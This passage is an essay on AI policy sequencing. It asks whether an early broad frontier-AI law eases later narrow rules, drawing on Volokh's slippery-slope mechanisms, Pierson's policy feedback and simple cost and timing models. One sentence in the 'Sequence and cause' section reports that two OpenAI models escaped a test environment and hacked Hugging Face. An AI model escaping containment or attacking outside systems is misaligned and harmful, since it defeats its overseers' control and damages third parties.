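# Does an early, broad AI law make later, narrower AI rules easier to pass?

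## The claim, the opposing view and the terms they use

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what to regulate first. Many proposals start with the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them, their cost or the developer's revenue. A broad first law of this kind gives those companies general duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents, or creates a regulator to supervise them. Narrower rules could follow, each on a single issue such as bias in hiring software or the electricity that data centres use.

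The first-step view is that a broad early law makes later, narrower rules easier to pass, because once a statute or a regulator is in place, each new rule takes fewer votes and less time, money and political effort. The one-shot view is that legislatures so rarely correct an early law that the first one must be right, or should wait. Both views are predictions about how legislatures, agencies and voters behave, so the historical record can help test them. But the people who make these predictions about AI have mostly argued from a handful of examples, and they have meant different things by "easier".

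### Statutes, agencies and preemption

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can put duties on companies directly, and it can set up a regulator, a public agency with staff and a budget, to enforce them. Often it also lets the agency write binding rules of its own, which lawyers call delegated rulemaking. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that Congress has long delegated much of its lawmaking to federal agencies, which turn broad statutes into specific rules. These rules need no new vote in Congress, but under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general US law on how agencies act, an AI regulator would have to put most substantive rules out for public comment before issuing them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) expects this requirement to cover criteria for certifying or restricting AI models, unless an exemption applies, such as those for military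 matters and emergencies.

An agency can do only what its statute authorizes. Expanding its powers requires an amendment, which must pass the legislature like any other bill. The amendment can reuse the older law's definitions, enforcement mechanisms and list of covered companies. A president or governor can act faster by executive order, which needs no vote. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI policy in North Carolina, notes that an order telling agencies to inventory their own AI systems faces fewer legal and drafting tests than a statute giving people recourse. Such an order, though, applies only to the government's own conduct.

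In the United States, both Congress and the states pass laws, and federal law overrides, or preempts, state law that conflicts with it. A federal statute can preempt state law expressly or by implication from its structure and purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019). Drafters can limit preemption with a savings clause, which specifies other laws that stay in force, but its effect depends greatly on its exact words, according to a one-page guide from Duke University (2022). One draft federal bill of 2026, the Great American AI Act, would leave in place state laws "of general applicability" and state laws on the deployment and use of AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Preemption matters here because a broad federal AI law might make later federal rules easier to pass while forbidding the states to pass their own.

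### The first-step view

Three law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), state the first-step view most plainly in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They wanted to settle a dispute between people who worry about the harms AI does now, such as discrimination, and people who worry about catastrophes that more advanced systems might cause. Some in the first group feared that talk of catastrophe would distract legislators from present harms. The three professors replied that regulating either kind of harm helps with regulating the other. Once some AI law exists, they wrote, lawmakers can meet new threats "by amending existing laws rather than creating new legislation from whole cloth".

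That sentence is easy to misapply because it puts rules on present harms first and rules on advanced AI later, the reverse of a frontier statute followed by a hiring rule. Tokson and colleagues make a different argument for that reverse order, based more on attention than on legal text. They argue that worry about catastrophe can bring momentum and money to AI regulation, and can recruit people who do not normally care much about privacy or discrimination. On their account, then, narrow laws make later broad ones easier to draft, while broad concerns add momentum for narrow laws. Both effects may work in both directions, but that would need to be shown.

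Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law-review article behind the shorter essay, add that passing a separate statute for every AI risk may be prohibitively difficult, costly or slow. They favour regulating the technology itself, from research and development onwards, with approval before release, though they also see a place for narrower laws. They think the hard step is identifying an issue and getting it on the agenda, and that a political culture that recognises one AI risk is more likely to recognise another. If they are right, the first law takes a large effort that later laws do not have to repeat. They support this with an analogy to climate change, backed by a survey in which people who recognised its immediate effects were more likely to change their minds about the problem as a whole. The survey is evidence about opinion and does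 not show how legislators would vote.

An early law could also help later ones in a more practical way, by creating expertise and institutions they can use. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) point out that both camps need public agencies with AI expertise, better ways to measure what AI systems do, independent auditors and a public system for tracking incidents. They offered this list as the basis for an alliance and did not predict later laws from it. But an agency that has hired people to test models for one danger has some of what it needs to test for another, and a bill that can rely on existing staff requires less from a legislature than one that must pay for new staff.

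### The one-shot view

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, think that hasty legislation does lasting damage. Statutes, they say, are "sticky" because companies reorganize their business around them and compliance work creates its own constituencies. Inertia then keeps even a badly designed law in force. Their chief AI example is the compute threshold, which limits a provision to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. Legislators wrote such thresholds into California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act to cover the largest models, but Dickinson and Frazier expect many more models to cross them. Tech Policy Press' *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* makes a similar complaint about rigid definitions in the RAISE Act and in California's later law, SB 53. Sticky laws can also have effects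 outside the state that passed them, as when a Californian flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard. People understood the flame-retardant chemicals' harm to health only afterwards.

If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want the law to include ways of correcting it. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so its defenders have to come back with evidence. A "sunrise" clause delays the start until some condition holds, such as the agency having staff who can evaluate what companies send it. Retrospective review requires someone to check, using measures fixed in advance, whether the law reduced the harm it targeted. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will do much of this, since voters reward visible action more than patient revision. They would rather rely on the common law, which judges develop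 case by case and which already makes manufacturers liable for defective products. Where a gap remains, they would accept a targeted and temporary statute. By proposing sunset clauses as a cure for stickiness, they in effect concede that stickiness depends partly on how a law is drafted.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* argues that governments should apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety for now. Borrowing a term from investment, it says this would preserve the "option value" of better information before governments impose costs they cannot reverse. The argument depends on those costs being irreversible, since waiting would gain legislatures much less if they could easily repair a mistaken law. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who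 held in 1980 that people have by far the most latitude when a technology first appears, and lose it as investment and habit settle around their early choices. While a legislature waits for information, companies may therefore make choices that are hard for it to change later.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that delegating rulemaking to agencies may not spare the legislature from correcting its own laws. The paper's reason is what administrative lawyers call ossification: required analyses, layers of review and the expectation of lawsuits have made rulemaking so slow that agencies increasingly avoid it, and a rule on a fast-moving technology may be useless by the time it takes effect.

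Yet one of Dickinson's own cases offers some support for both views. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 began as a law against intruders into government computer systems. In 1996 Congress widened it to cover practically any machine connected to the internet, and employers and prosecutors could then plausibly apply it to a worker who checked private email against office policy. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, by six votes to three. Dickinson presents this as a warning, but Congress extended the statute by amendment within ten years, much as Tokson and colleagues would predict. The correction took another 25 years. This is a single case, but it suggests that the two views could both be true, since the first-step view is about adding to a law and the one-shot view is about correcting its mistakes.

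### Imperfect bills and slippery slopes

Salib had replied to this line of thought before Frazier wrote with Dickinson. In June 2025, while the RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature, *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) addressed Frazier's objections to the bill: vague terms, an overstretched attorney general, penalties of the wrong size and too few auditors. Salib did not think these objections were false, but he argued that they apply to any law. Anyone who rejects a bill on such grounds, he argued, needs to describe a better bill and have some reason to expect it. He saw no sign of one coming from Congress, so he thought rejection would probably lead to a worse law or none. He added that the RAISE Act covered only developers spending at least $100 million on training and let them choose their own safeguards.

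Salib, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, does not rely on the first-step view in this argument. A law against mass-casualty disasters could be worth having even if it made no later law easier to pass. He discusses later laws at only two points. One is that other states could copy a well-drafted statute more easily than write their own, which is a first-step claim on a small scale. The other is that Congress could still preempt bad state laws if they multiplied. He forecast that Congress would pass no AI safety law soon, and that has held so far, although bills have been introduced. Two House members and four cosponsors introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how it would displace parts of several state laws, including the RAISE Act. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

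Some companies have accepted the first-step prediction and treated it as a reason to oppose early laws. Shortly before California's legislature voted on SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies opposed even this modest bill as, in Albergotti's phrase, the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI's letter to the governor, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA, which dates from 1970, looked like a simple requirement but, on Albergotti's account, tied the state up in long legal battles. It is an imperfect parallel, because those burdens came from litigation under one statute and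 did not require a second. Anthropic, however, supported SB 53, saying that it would formalise what developers already did.

Opposition of this kind can defeat a measure that would otherwise pass on its merits, because some of the people who like the measure fear what it will lead to. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh calls this the "slippery slope inefficiency" in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2002), a catalogue of the ways in which one decision can bring about another. The first-step view can therefore make a frontier law harder to pass. The more convincingly the law's supporters promise that other rules will follow, the more reason they give opponents of those rules to fight the law.

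OpenAI has since changed its position considerably. In August 2026 it asked California to add to SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company called the law an "important foundation" and wanted it to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. By September Lehane (2026) had written in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "No first step will be perfect" and that common state laws could form a baseline for Congress to codify. One motive may be commercial. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could act as a "moat" around established developers, who can absorb the expense better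 than newcomers, though he acknowledged that the protections might also be needed.

### Four meanings of "easier"

When people say that a broad first law makes a narrow rule easier, they may mean any of the following:

1. An agency can issue the narrow rule without a new vote of the legislature.
2. The legislature passes the narrow rule sooner, as an amendment to the broad law.
3. The narrow rule needs fewer votes, or its supporters spend less money and effort on getting them.
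4. The public is more willing to accept the narrow rule.

An agency can act alone only if a statute gives it the power to make rules, so a broad law that imposes duties without delegating that power doesn't make later rules easier in this way. Where the power exists, it would count against the claim if the agency didn't use it, took as long to make a rule as a legislature takes to pass a bill, or lost in court. The technology industry seems to regard delegation as important. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* reported that when the White House proposed a framework for federal AI legislation in March 2026, companies welcomed it partly because it avoided a new federal rulemaking agency.

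For amendments, the first-step view fails if amendments to a broad law pass no faster and no more often than comparable separate bills on the same subject, however many amendments there are. Separate bills do pass without a broad federal statute to build on. State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, a little under one in eight, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that most state AI bills do not regulate how AI systems are built.

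Roll calls record votes, and lobbying accounts record spending. It would be evidence against the claim that the first law made later rules easier to pass if majorities stayed as thin as before, or if opponents who had learned to organise during the first fight spent more. In a footnote, Volokh distinguishes between making a rule politically easier to enact and making it easier to implement once enacted. A public register of AI developers, for example, would make many later rules cheaper to enforce, which might win over a legislator who worries about the budget but would do little to persuade one who objects to the rule itself.

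Surveys and experiments can show whether members of the public who know of a first AI law become more willing to support a second. Unchanged support would count against the claim. A fall in support would count more heavily against it, and is quite possible, since people may conclude that the government has already dealt with AI.

### Sequence and cause

Even a clear record of narrow rules following broad ones would not by itself show that the broad laws made the narrow rules easier to pass, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the broad laws. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the narrow rule passes within, say, five years if the broad law is in force, and *p*₀ the probability that it passes in the same period if the broad law is not in force. The first-step view is that *p*₁ is greater than *p*₀. A case in which the narrow rule followed the broad law shows only that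 *p*₁ is not zero.

Volokh, who thinks slippery slopes are real, concedes that it is often hard to tell whether the first step caused the later result. He closes with two newspaper reports about Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993 an officer of the regional health commission denied any slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places, saying the commission was concerned about minors' access to cigarette machines. In 2000 the same commission banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. But attitudes to smoking had hardened across the country in those seven years, so the ban might have come even if the commission had never considered the machines.

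OpenAI's request of August 2026 presents the same difficulty. SB 53 was in force, so there was a law to amend. But a month earlier, two of the company's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The existing law may have made the request easier to frame, or the incident may have led to a demand that would have taken some other form without the law. The one-shot view needs the same care, because a statute that nobody has amended for thirty years may be hard to amend, or people may be content with it.

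### Two narrow rules as tests

Two examples of narrower rules make the question more concrete. The first is a bias test for hiring software. Before an employer uses software that ranks job applicants, someone must check whether it treats them differently by sex or race, and report the result. Tokson and colleagues mention a case of such bias in Amazon's hiring algorithm, which downgraded women after learning from data in which the company had hired men more often. The second rule requires data centre operators to report how much energy they use. Electricity is already on the federal agenda. Stateside's *Federal AI Preemption vs. State Reality* (2026) lists preventing a surge in electricity costs among the principles of the White House framework.

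The bias rule resembles a frontier law in subject, since both require somebody to test what a model does. But it applies to different parties, namely employers and the vendors of hiring software. Many of them are far below any threshold of computing power or revenue, so an amendment would have to widen the law's coverage as well as add a duty. The energy rule would apply to several of the same large companies as the frontier law, but it concerns buildings and power supply, which an energy agency knows much more about than an AI safety regulator does. If a frontier law made the bias rule easier to pass but not the energy rule, shared expertise would be the likelier explanation. An effect on the energy rule alone would suggest that the ready-made list of covered companies had helped.

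## Theory: how a first law can lower the cost of the next

Lawyers and political scientists have described several ways in which one law can make another easier to pass. Each fails under different conditions, so a frontier law might help the bias rule but not the energy rule. Volokh gives the longest list. He wrote it for people who like a first measure, A, but fear that it will lead others to adopt a second measure, B. People who want B can also use the list to see how A might help them. Volokh adds that none of these processes works automatically.

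### Costs that the first law has already paid

Volokh's first example is gun registration, which some gun owners oppose because they expect confiscation to follow. To confiscate guns without a register, a government would have to search every home, rely on informers or accept that many people will keep their guns. With a register, it could search only the homes of registered owners who do not hand theirs in. The US Constitution also forbids general searches of homes, but a magistrate might treat an entry in the register as sufficient reason for a warrant. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh says nobody can be sure that registration helped to cause it.

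His second example shows how lowering a cost can win votes. A city is considering video cameras on its street lamps. Under plan A, it would delete the recordings quickly and not use face recognition. Under plan B, it would keep the recordings and use face recognition. Ignoring cost, 20% of voters oppose both plans, 20% want only A, and 60% prefer B but would accept A. But 30% of each of the last two groups think cameras are too expensive. At the start, B would get 70% of the 60%, or 42%, and fail. A would get that 42% plus 70% of the 20% who want only A, for a total of 56%, and pass. Once the city has bought the cameras, their cost is no longer an objection, and B passes with 60%.

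No voter in this example changes their mind about surveillance. The extra 18 points come from people who liked B from the start but not its price. If they had objected on principle, buying the cameras would not have gained their support. Buying the cameras also would not lead to B if the constitution forbids B, or if the city deliberately buys cameras that cannot work with face recognition.

A regulator is a fixed cost of the same kind. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator costs 100 units to set up and each rule costs 20 to run. Suppose also that a legislature passes a rule only if it values the rule above its cost, and that it values a bias rule for hiring software at 70. On its own, the rule would need a new regulator and cost 120, so it fails. If a frontier law has already created the regulator, the rule costs only 20 and passes.

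That calculation assumes that the bias rule can use everything set up under the first law. But the people who test whether a model could help someone build a weapon are not discrimination statisticians. The two rules may be able to share the regulator's offices, lawyers and complaint system, but perhaps not most of its laboratory and technical staff. Suppose only a quarter of the set-up cost is shareable. The bias rule then costs another 75 units to set up and 20 to run, so it fails again, at 95 against 70.

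More generally, if *s* is the shareable fraction of the set-up cost, a later rule costs 100 × (1 − *s*) + 20. The bias rule passes only if *s* is greater than one half. The first law makes no difference to a rule worth more than 120, which would pass anyway, or to one worth less than 20, which would fail even if it could use the regulator for free. If the whole set-up cost is shareable, the first law decides the outcome for any rule worth between 20 and 120, but if only a quarter is shareable, it does so only for rules worth between 95 and 120.

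The regulator doesn't have to come from a frontier law either. If the same staff could run three narrow rules worth 70 each, the rules would together be worth 210 and cost 160. A legislature could pass them as a package and set up a regulator at the same time. Where a suitable agency already exists, as it may for energy reporting, the set-up cost isn't an obstacle, so an AI regulator saves the energy rule little.

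Legislators who pass the first law bear its set-up cost of 100 units, while the savings go to later rules and perhaps to later legislators. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that elected politicians heavily discount such distant effects. His example is David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 refused to spend political capital on a pension shortfall due in 2010 because it was "some other guy's problem". A frontier law will therefore usually have to be worth its full cost even without the later savings.

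### The cost of learning how

Some people oppose a new kind of policy because they expect the government to run it badly. Volokh gives the example of school vouchers, which let parents pay for private schools with public money. A small voucher scheme teaches officials which schools to admit and how to supervise them. If the scheme works tolerably well after a few difficult years, people who liked the idea but doubted the government's competence may support a larger one. An AI regulator could gain trust in a similar way by showing that it can read technical reports, keep trade secrets and act on what it finds.

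It could also lose that trust. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, a blog version of the same argument, notes that if the small scheme fails totally, voters may become still more sceptical about the large one. This mechanism therefore depends on how well the first law works, or at least on how well people think it works. They may credit a law with an improvement that had other causes. People are especially likely to misjudge a frontier law meant to prevent rare disasters. Several years without a disaster would look like success even if none would have happened without the law, and one serious accident might look like failure even if the law had prevented others.

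### People who dislike the middle position

Many people assume that if voters would reject B today, they would also reject it after A has passed. Volokh agrees that this is often right, and shows when. Suppose 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want cameras without face recognition, and 30% want cameras with it. Suppose also that everyone at either end prefers the middle option to the opposite end. These preferences are called single-peaked, because each voter's liking falls on either side of a favourite. The middle 40% can join the voters who want face recognition to install the cameras, then join those who wanted no cameras to block face recognition, so installing cameras does not lead to face recognition.

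The result changes if some people have multi-peaked preferences, meaning that they like both ends better than the middle. In the earlier camera example, 18% of voters most want no cameras, because of the expense, but would rather use them fully once the city has paid for them. They therefore oppose A and then support B. Volokh treats the cost mechanism as one case of this more general mechanism.

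Voters may also dislike a middle position for reasons other than expense. Volokh imagines a vote on vouchers that parents can use at secular private schools but not at religious ones. Some voters want no vouchers at all but think that excluding religious schools is worse than including them. He assumes that any change needs 55% of the vote, to account for the obstacles a bill faces in a legislature. In his example, vouchers for all private schools get only 50% if proposed first. Secular vouchers get 60%, and extending them to religious schools then also gets 60%. Voters who wanted only secular vouchers have then helped bring about the result they like least.

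A frontier law could leave some legislators in the same position. They might prefer no AI regulator, but think that if one exists, it is indefensible for it to study unlikely disasters while ignoring discrimination against job applicants. They would support the bias rule only after the frontier law had passed. Others might dislike the law but dislike seeing companies flout it even more, and so vote for tougher enforcement. That would strengthen the original law without adding a rule on a new subject. If few legislators reason in either of these ways, and most who opposed the first law want less regulation, this mechanism has no effect.

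### Inferences from the law's existence

Unlike the mechanisms above, Volokh's attitude-altering mechanism works by changing people's opinions of B. Most people don't have time to study most policies, so they treat a law's existence as some evidence that it is sensible. A person who knows nothing about the drug peyote may reasonably conclude from Congress's ban that it is dangerous. Similarly, people who learn that the government supervises AI developers may conclude that AI needs supervision, and view the next proposal more favorably.

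Volokh expects this effect to be stronger where people have no firm views, where they trust the legal system, and where the subject seems to need expert judgment. He calls these expectations plausible but unproven. AI seems to need expert judgment more than most subjects do. The effect should be weaker where people see a law as a favour to special interests, as some might see a frontier law that large developers had asked for.

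Much also depends on which principle people see in the law. People could take red-light cameras to mean that police may photograph people breaking the law or, much more broadly, that police may record anything done in public. Only the broader principle supports cameras on every street. Similarly, people might take a frontier law to mean that governments should regulate AI, which would help the bias rule, or that governments should step in only when AI threatens many lives, which could hurt it.

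A first law may also change which proposals look moderate. In an experiment Volokh cites, half the participants thought a mid-priced camera was a better deal than a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive third model, participants favoured the mid-priced camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. After a broad AI law has passed, a bias audit may look modest beside proposals to license every model, or even too small to bother with. Volokh thinks people often ignore small changes or defer to others about them, which gives the advantage to whichever side is better organised. If a rule burdens a few companies and helps many job applicants a little, the better-organised side could well be its opponents.

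### Inferences about who is winning

Legislators also have to guess how much a vote will hurt them at the next election. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, its supporters said that the National Rifle Association no longer controlled Congress. Volokh argues that a victory like this can help the next gun bill through what he calls political momentum. The number of voters on each side has not changed, but legislators do not know exactly how strong a movement is. They treat a victory as evidence of its strength, and some will avoid opposing a movement that appears to be winning. Activists and donors make similar estimates, because they prefer to put their effort into fights they might win.

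The effect can spread to subjects that have no technical connection with the first law, because the winning movement can turn to whatever it wants next. But a victory for groups worried about catastrophic AI will help the bias rule only if those groups, or legislators who want their favour, care about bias. The victory must also be clear to legislators, who, Volokh suggests, learn little about either side's strength from a compromise in which both gain something. A federal law that imposed a new duty on developers, as safety groups want, and preempted state laws, as the companies want, would be such a compromise. Blocking a modest measure does not always help its opponents, however, since it can anger the public enough to produce a stronger one.

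### New constituencies and their opponents

A law can change each side's actual strength as well as its apparent strength. In Volokh's example, half of the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%. The other half support it by 75% to 25%, so the ban loses with 52.5% against. The legislature then requires expensive safety training for new buyers, and over the years the share of voters who own guns falls to 40%. Opposition falls to 47% and the ban can pass, although neither group has changed its views. A new agency can have a similar effect, because its employees and the people it serves have a reason to want it to grow.

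Political scientists call these effects policy feedback. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviewed the evidence then available and found that policies affect later politics in two main ways. They give people resources and incentives, and they change how people understand politics. Civil War pensions are an example of the first, because Union veterans organised to demand better pensions after Congress had begun to make them more generous. In Sweden, trade unions administered unemployment insurance, which gave workers a strong reason to join, and the larger unions then had more influence over later policy. A frontier law would create work for model testers, auditors and compliance lawyers, who might then lobby for further rules that would create more.

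Laws also lead their opponents to organise. In the early 1970s Congress passed regulatory statutes that each covered many industries, whereas earlier ones had usually covered only one. Executives in different industries began to see that they had common interests. According to the political scientist David Vogel, whose work Pierson reports, this led them to form or revive organisations such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. The closest parallel in AI would be a law that imposed general duties on companies of every kind. A frontier law limited to a few developers might provoke less organised opposition, but those developers have plenty of money and already know each other.

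Feedback from the first law helps a narrow rule only if the law's new supporters want that particular rule and outweigh the opponents the law has stirred up. People who audit models for catastrophic risk might well welcome a rule requiring bias audits, but they have no obvious reason to care about one on data centres' electricity use.

The general public may notice very little effect from a frontier AI law. Pierson draws on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, who argued that voters respond to a policy only if they can see some result and can trace it to a government decision. Voters can do both with a pension cheque but neither with an AI disaster that didn't happen, so a frontier law is unlikely to create a large body of grateful voters as pensions did. A rule requiring employers to tell rejected applicants that software had ranked them would be much more visible.

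### Expertise, definitions and reporting channels

The first law may also make some later policies easier for officials to carry out than others. During the Depression of the 1930s, Swedish officials could build on the country's experience of running public works when they wanted the government to spend more to end the slump. Britain had a well-developed system of unemployment insurance, so its officials found it easier to extend benefits than to create jobs.

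Pierson nevertheless thought this was the least well established part of the theory, partly because a particular law is more likely to create specialised skills than general competence, which usually has other and older sources. This is a problem for the first-step view. Many existing agencies already have the skills that transfer easily to the bias rule, such as drafting rules and running inspections, while the skills that only a frontier law would create, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, may be of little use for anything else. In the worked example, this is a reason to expect the shareable fraction to be small for a rule as different as the one on hiring bias, and larger for a rule on, say, the cybersecurity of AI models.

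Definitions that an amendment can reuse and existing channels for companies' confidential reports may transfer more easily than skills. Pierson similarly describes how officials tend to treat a new problem as a variant of one they have already handled. After governments had used social insurance against one risk to income, they came to see it as the natural response to others. But people can also learn that a policy was a mistake. Middle-class reformers in the United States regarded the Civil War pensions as a scandal of political patronage, and their distaste held back federal social spending until the 1930s. The pensions had also mobilised veterans, who became a constituency for more spending.

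This kind of learning probably affects some stages of lawmaking more than others. Pierson expected it to matter most when a few experts are drafting detailed options on a complex subject, and less when a legislature chooses what to discuss or how to vote. If so, reusable definitions will save drafters a lot of work but may not win many votes.

### Increasing returns

These effects may build on each other. Pierson uses the term path dependence for processes with increasing returns, in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The probability of drawing red starts at one half, then rises to two thirds after one red draw and to three quarters after two red draws.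 By the thousandth draw, a single ball changes the mixture by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Almost any final mixture is possible at the start, but the early draws largely determine which one results.

The economist Brian Arthur, who studied why some technologies drive out their rivals, identified four conditions that produce this pattern, and Pierson applies them to politics:

1. Setting up is expensive, so people want to keep using what they have already paid for.
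2. People get better at using a system as they gain experience of it.
3. A system becomes more useful to each person as others adopt it.
4. People back the option that they expect to win, which helps it to win.

An AI law could meet all four. The first two are the set-up and learning costs described above. The third would apply if developers, auditors and several states used the same definition of a covered model, because a new rule with that definition would fit everyone's existing systems. The fourth would apply if companies expected later rules to follow the same pattern and prepared for them.

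Increasing returns help only the rules that continue along the same path. Each new user of a definition based on computing power makes it harder to switch to another, which a rule on hiring software may need. Early events also matter most, which is why Pierson expected feedback to be strongest where interest groups are not yet well established. A first AI law should therefore change less if it comes after the industry has built a large lobby.

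In 1993 Pierson wrote that nobody knew how common feedback effects were, because researchers had mostly collected single cases in which they appeared. In 2000 he argued that increasing returns were widespread in politics, though not present in every part of it. Later work has found clear exceptions. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, which followed a panel of Americans after the Affordable Care Act of 2010, argues that party loyalty and distrust of government can offset feedback, and that both the benefits and the burdens of a policy shape opinion.

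### Predictions

Several of these mechanisms could produce the same sequence of laws, so counting later rules is not enough to distinguish them. The timing and subject matter of those rules can help. For example, the effects of momentum should appear soon after a victory, while a new constituency takes years to grow. Legislators' stated reasons for changing sides are also useful, though less reliable.

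| Mechanism | What should happen if it works | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared set-up cost | Rules that can use the regulator's existing staff, data or powers pass more often than rules that need new ones. | Rules close to the regulator's work do no better than distant ones. |
| Learning how | Support for later rules rises when the first law runs well and falls when it visibly fails. | Support is the same however the first law turns out. |
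| Multi-peaked preferences | Some legislators who voted against the first law vote for the later rule, citing waste or unfairness. | Only people who backed the first law back the later rule. |
| Changed attitudes | People without firm views become more favourable, mainly to rules that rest on the same principle. | Their views do not move, or they conclude that the problem is solved. |
| Political momentum | The winning movement's next bill gains votes quickly, even on a different subject. | Clear victories bring no new votes. |
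| New constituencies | Groups that the first law created or enlarged lobby for the later rule. | The groups that grow most are opponents. |
| Agency expertise | The agency makes rules faster on subjects near its original work than a new agency would. | It is no faster, or its specialists are of no use for the new subject. |
| Reusable text | Later bills borrow the first law's definitions and reporting channels, and take less time to draft. | Drafters start afresh, or spend as long adapting the old text. |
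| Increasing returns | Each further rule on the same framework comes more easily than the last, while rules that need another framework become harder. | The effort needed for each new rule stays the same or grows. |

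## Theory: how a first law can freeze policy or raise the cost of the next

Increasing returns help later rules that fit the first law, but they can also make a mistaken first law hard to replace. Barnett (2022) raised this worry about AI in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Artists were campaigning for stricter copyright law, and some people who feared catastrophic AI wanted to support them because limits on training data would slow AI development. Barnett thought such limits might also keep useful data from AI safety researchers, and that a legislature has more choice before it sets up a regulatory structure than afterwards. He made an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away, since a poor law might then be the best anyone could get. One commenter replied that it was "surely folly" to expect nearly optimal regulation at the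 first attempt, and would support anything better than nothing, after allowing for the risk of getting stuck with it.

### Passing now or waiting

Who is right depends largely on how quickly legislatures replace flawed laws. Suppose a legislature can pass a flawed law now or wait for a good one. The flawed law yields a benefit of *v* a year, compared with having no law, and a good law replaces it at a rate of *r* a year. If the legislature waits, it gets no benefit until a good law arrives, which happens at a rate of *s* a year. On the day it takes effect, the good law is worth *W*, the sum of all its future benefits, discounted at a yearly rate *d* because people value later benefits less.

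Let *V* be the value of passing the flawed law now. The yearly return on *V*, which is *dV*, has to equal the year's benefit plus the chance of exchanging *V* for *W*:

*dV* = *v* + *r*(*W* − *V*), so *V* = (*v* + *rW*)/(*d* + *r*).

Waiting follows the same formula with no yearly benefit and with *s* in place of *r*, so it is worth *sW*/(*d* + *s*).

With invented figures of *W* = 100, *d* = 0.05, *v* = 1 and *s* = 0.2, waiting is worth 80. If *r* is 0.05, a flawed law lasts 20 years on average and passing it is worth 60, so the legislature should wait. If *r* is 0.2, the law lasts five years on average and passing it is worth 84. The two options are worth the same when *r* is 0.15.

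In general, passing the flawed law is better when *r* is greater than *s* − *f*(*d* + *s*), where *f* is the flawed law's yearly benefit as a share of the good law's. In this example, a good law worth 100 at a discount rate of 5% yields 5 a year, so *f* is one fifth. A flawed law that does some good is therefore worth passing even if it delays the good law a little. The one-shot view holds only if *r* is well below *s* or the flawed law does harm.

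The same symbols can describe a narrow later rule. Let *W* be the value of the bias rule for hiring software, *r* the rate at which it arrives once a frontier law exists, and *s* the rate without one. A rate of 0.2 a year gives the rule a 63% chance of passing within five years, and a rate of 0.05 gives it 22%. *r* and *s* express the probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₀ as rates, and the first-step view is that *r* exceeds *s*.

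Changing one assumption at a time shows what else matters:

| Change to the example | Value of waiting | Lowest *r* at which passing is as good as waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0.15 |
| The good law takes 20 years on average if the legislature waits (*s* = 0.05) | 50 | 0.03 |
| The flawed law yields 3 a year | 80 | 0.05 |
| The flawed law does net harm of 1 a year | 80 | 0.25 |
| Each year without a law carries a 2% risk of a disaster that would destroy the value of any later law, and the flawed law removes this risk | 74 | 0.10 |

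Salib's argument for the RAISE Act, that nobody had shown a better law was coming, corresponds to the second row. Dickinson and Frazier fear the fourth row, in which even fairly quick correction isn't enough. The last row covers irreversible disasters, which the basic model leaves out. Everyday harm that a flawed law would prevent already counts in *v*, but an irreversible disaster would also take away the chance to legislate better later.

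The model leaves out several other possibilities. A legislature may learn enough by waiting to write a better law, or it may learn more by watching a flawed one operate, so *W* may differ between the two paths. The replacement could be worse than the original. An accident could suddenly raise both *r* and *s*, and the two rates may change as the industry grows.

### Today's law as tomorrow's default

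The simplest reason to expect a low *r* is that a correction has to get past the same veto points as the original law. In the US, these are the two chambers of Congress, the president and, for most bills, the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster in the Senate. A flawed law stays in place if a correction fails at any of them. Elections can add another obstacle. Ortner's *A theory of political gridlock* models two parties that must agree before anything passes, and finds that electoral considerations can lead to periods of inaction.

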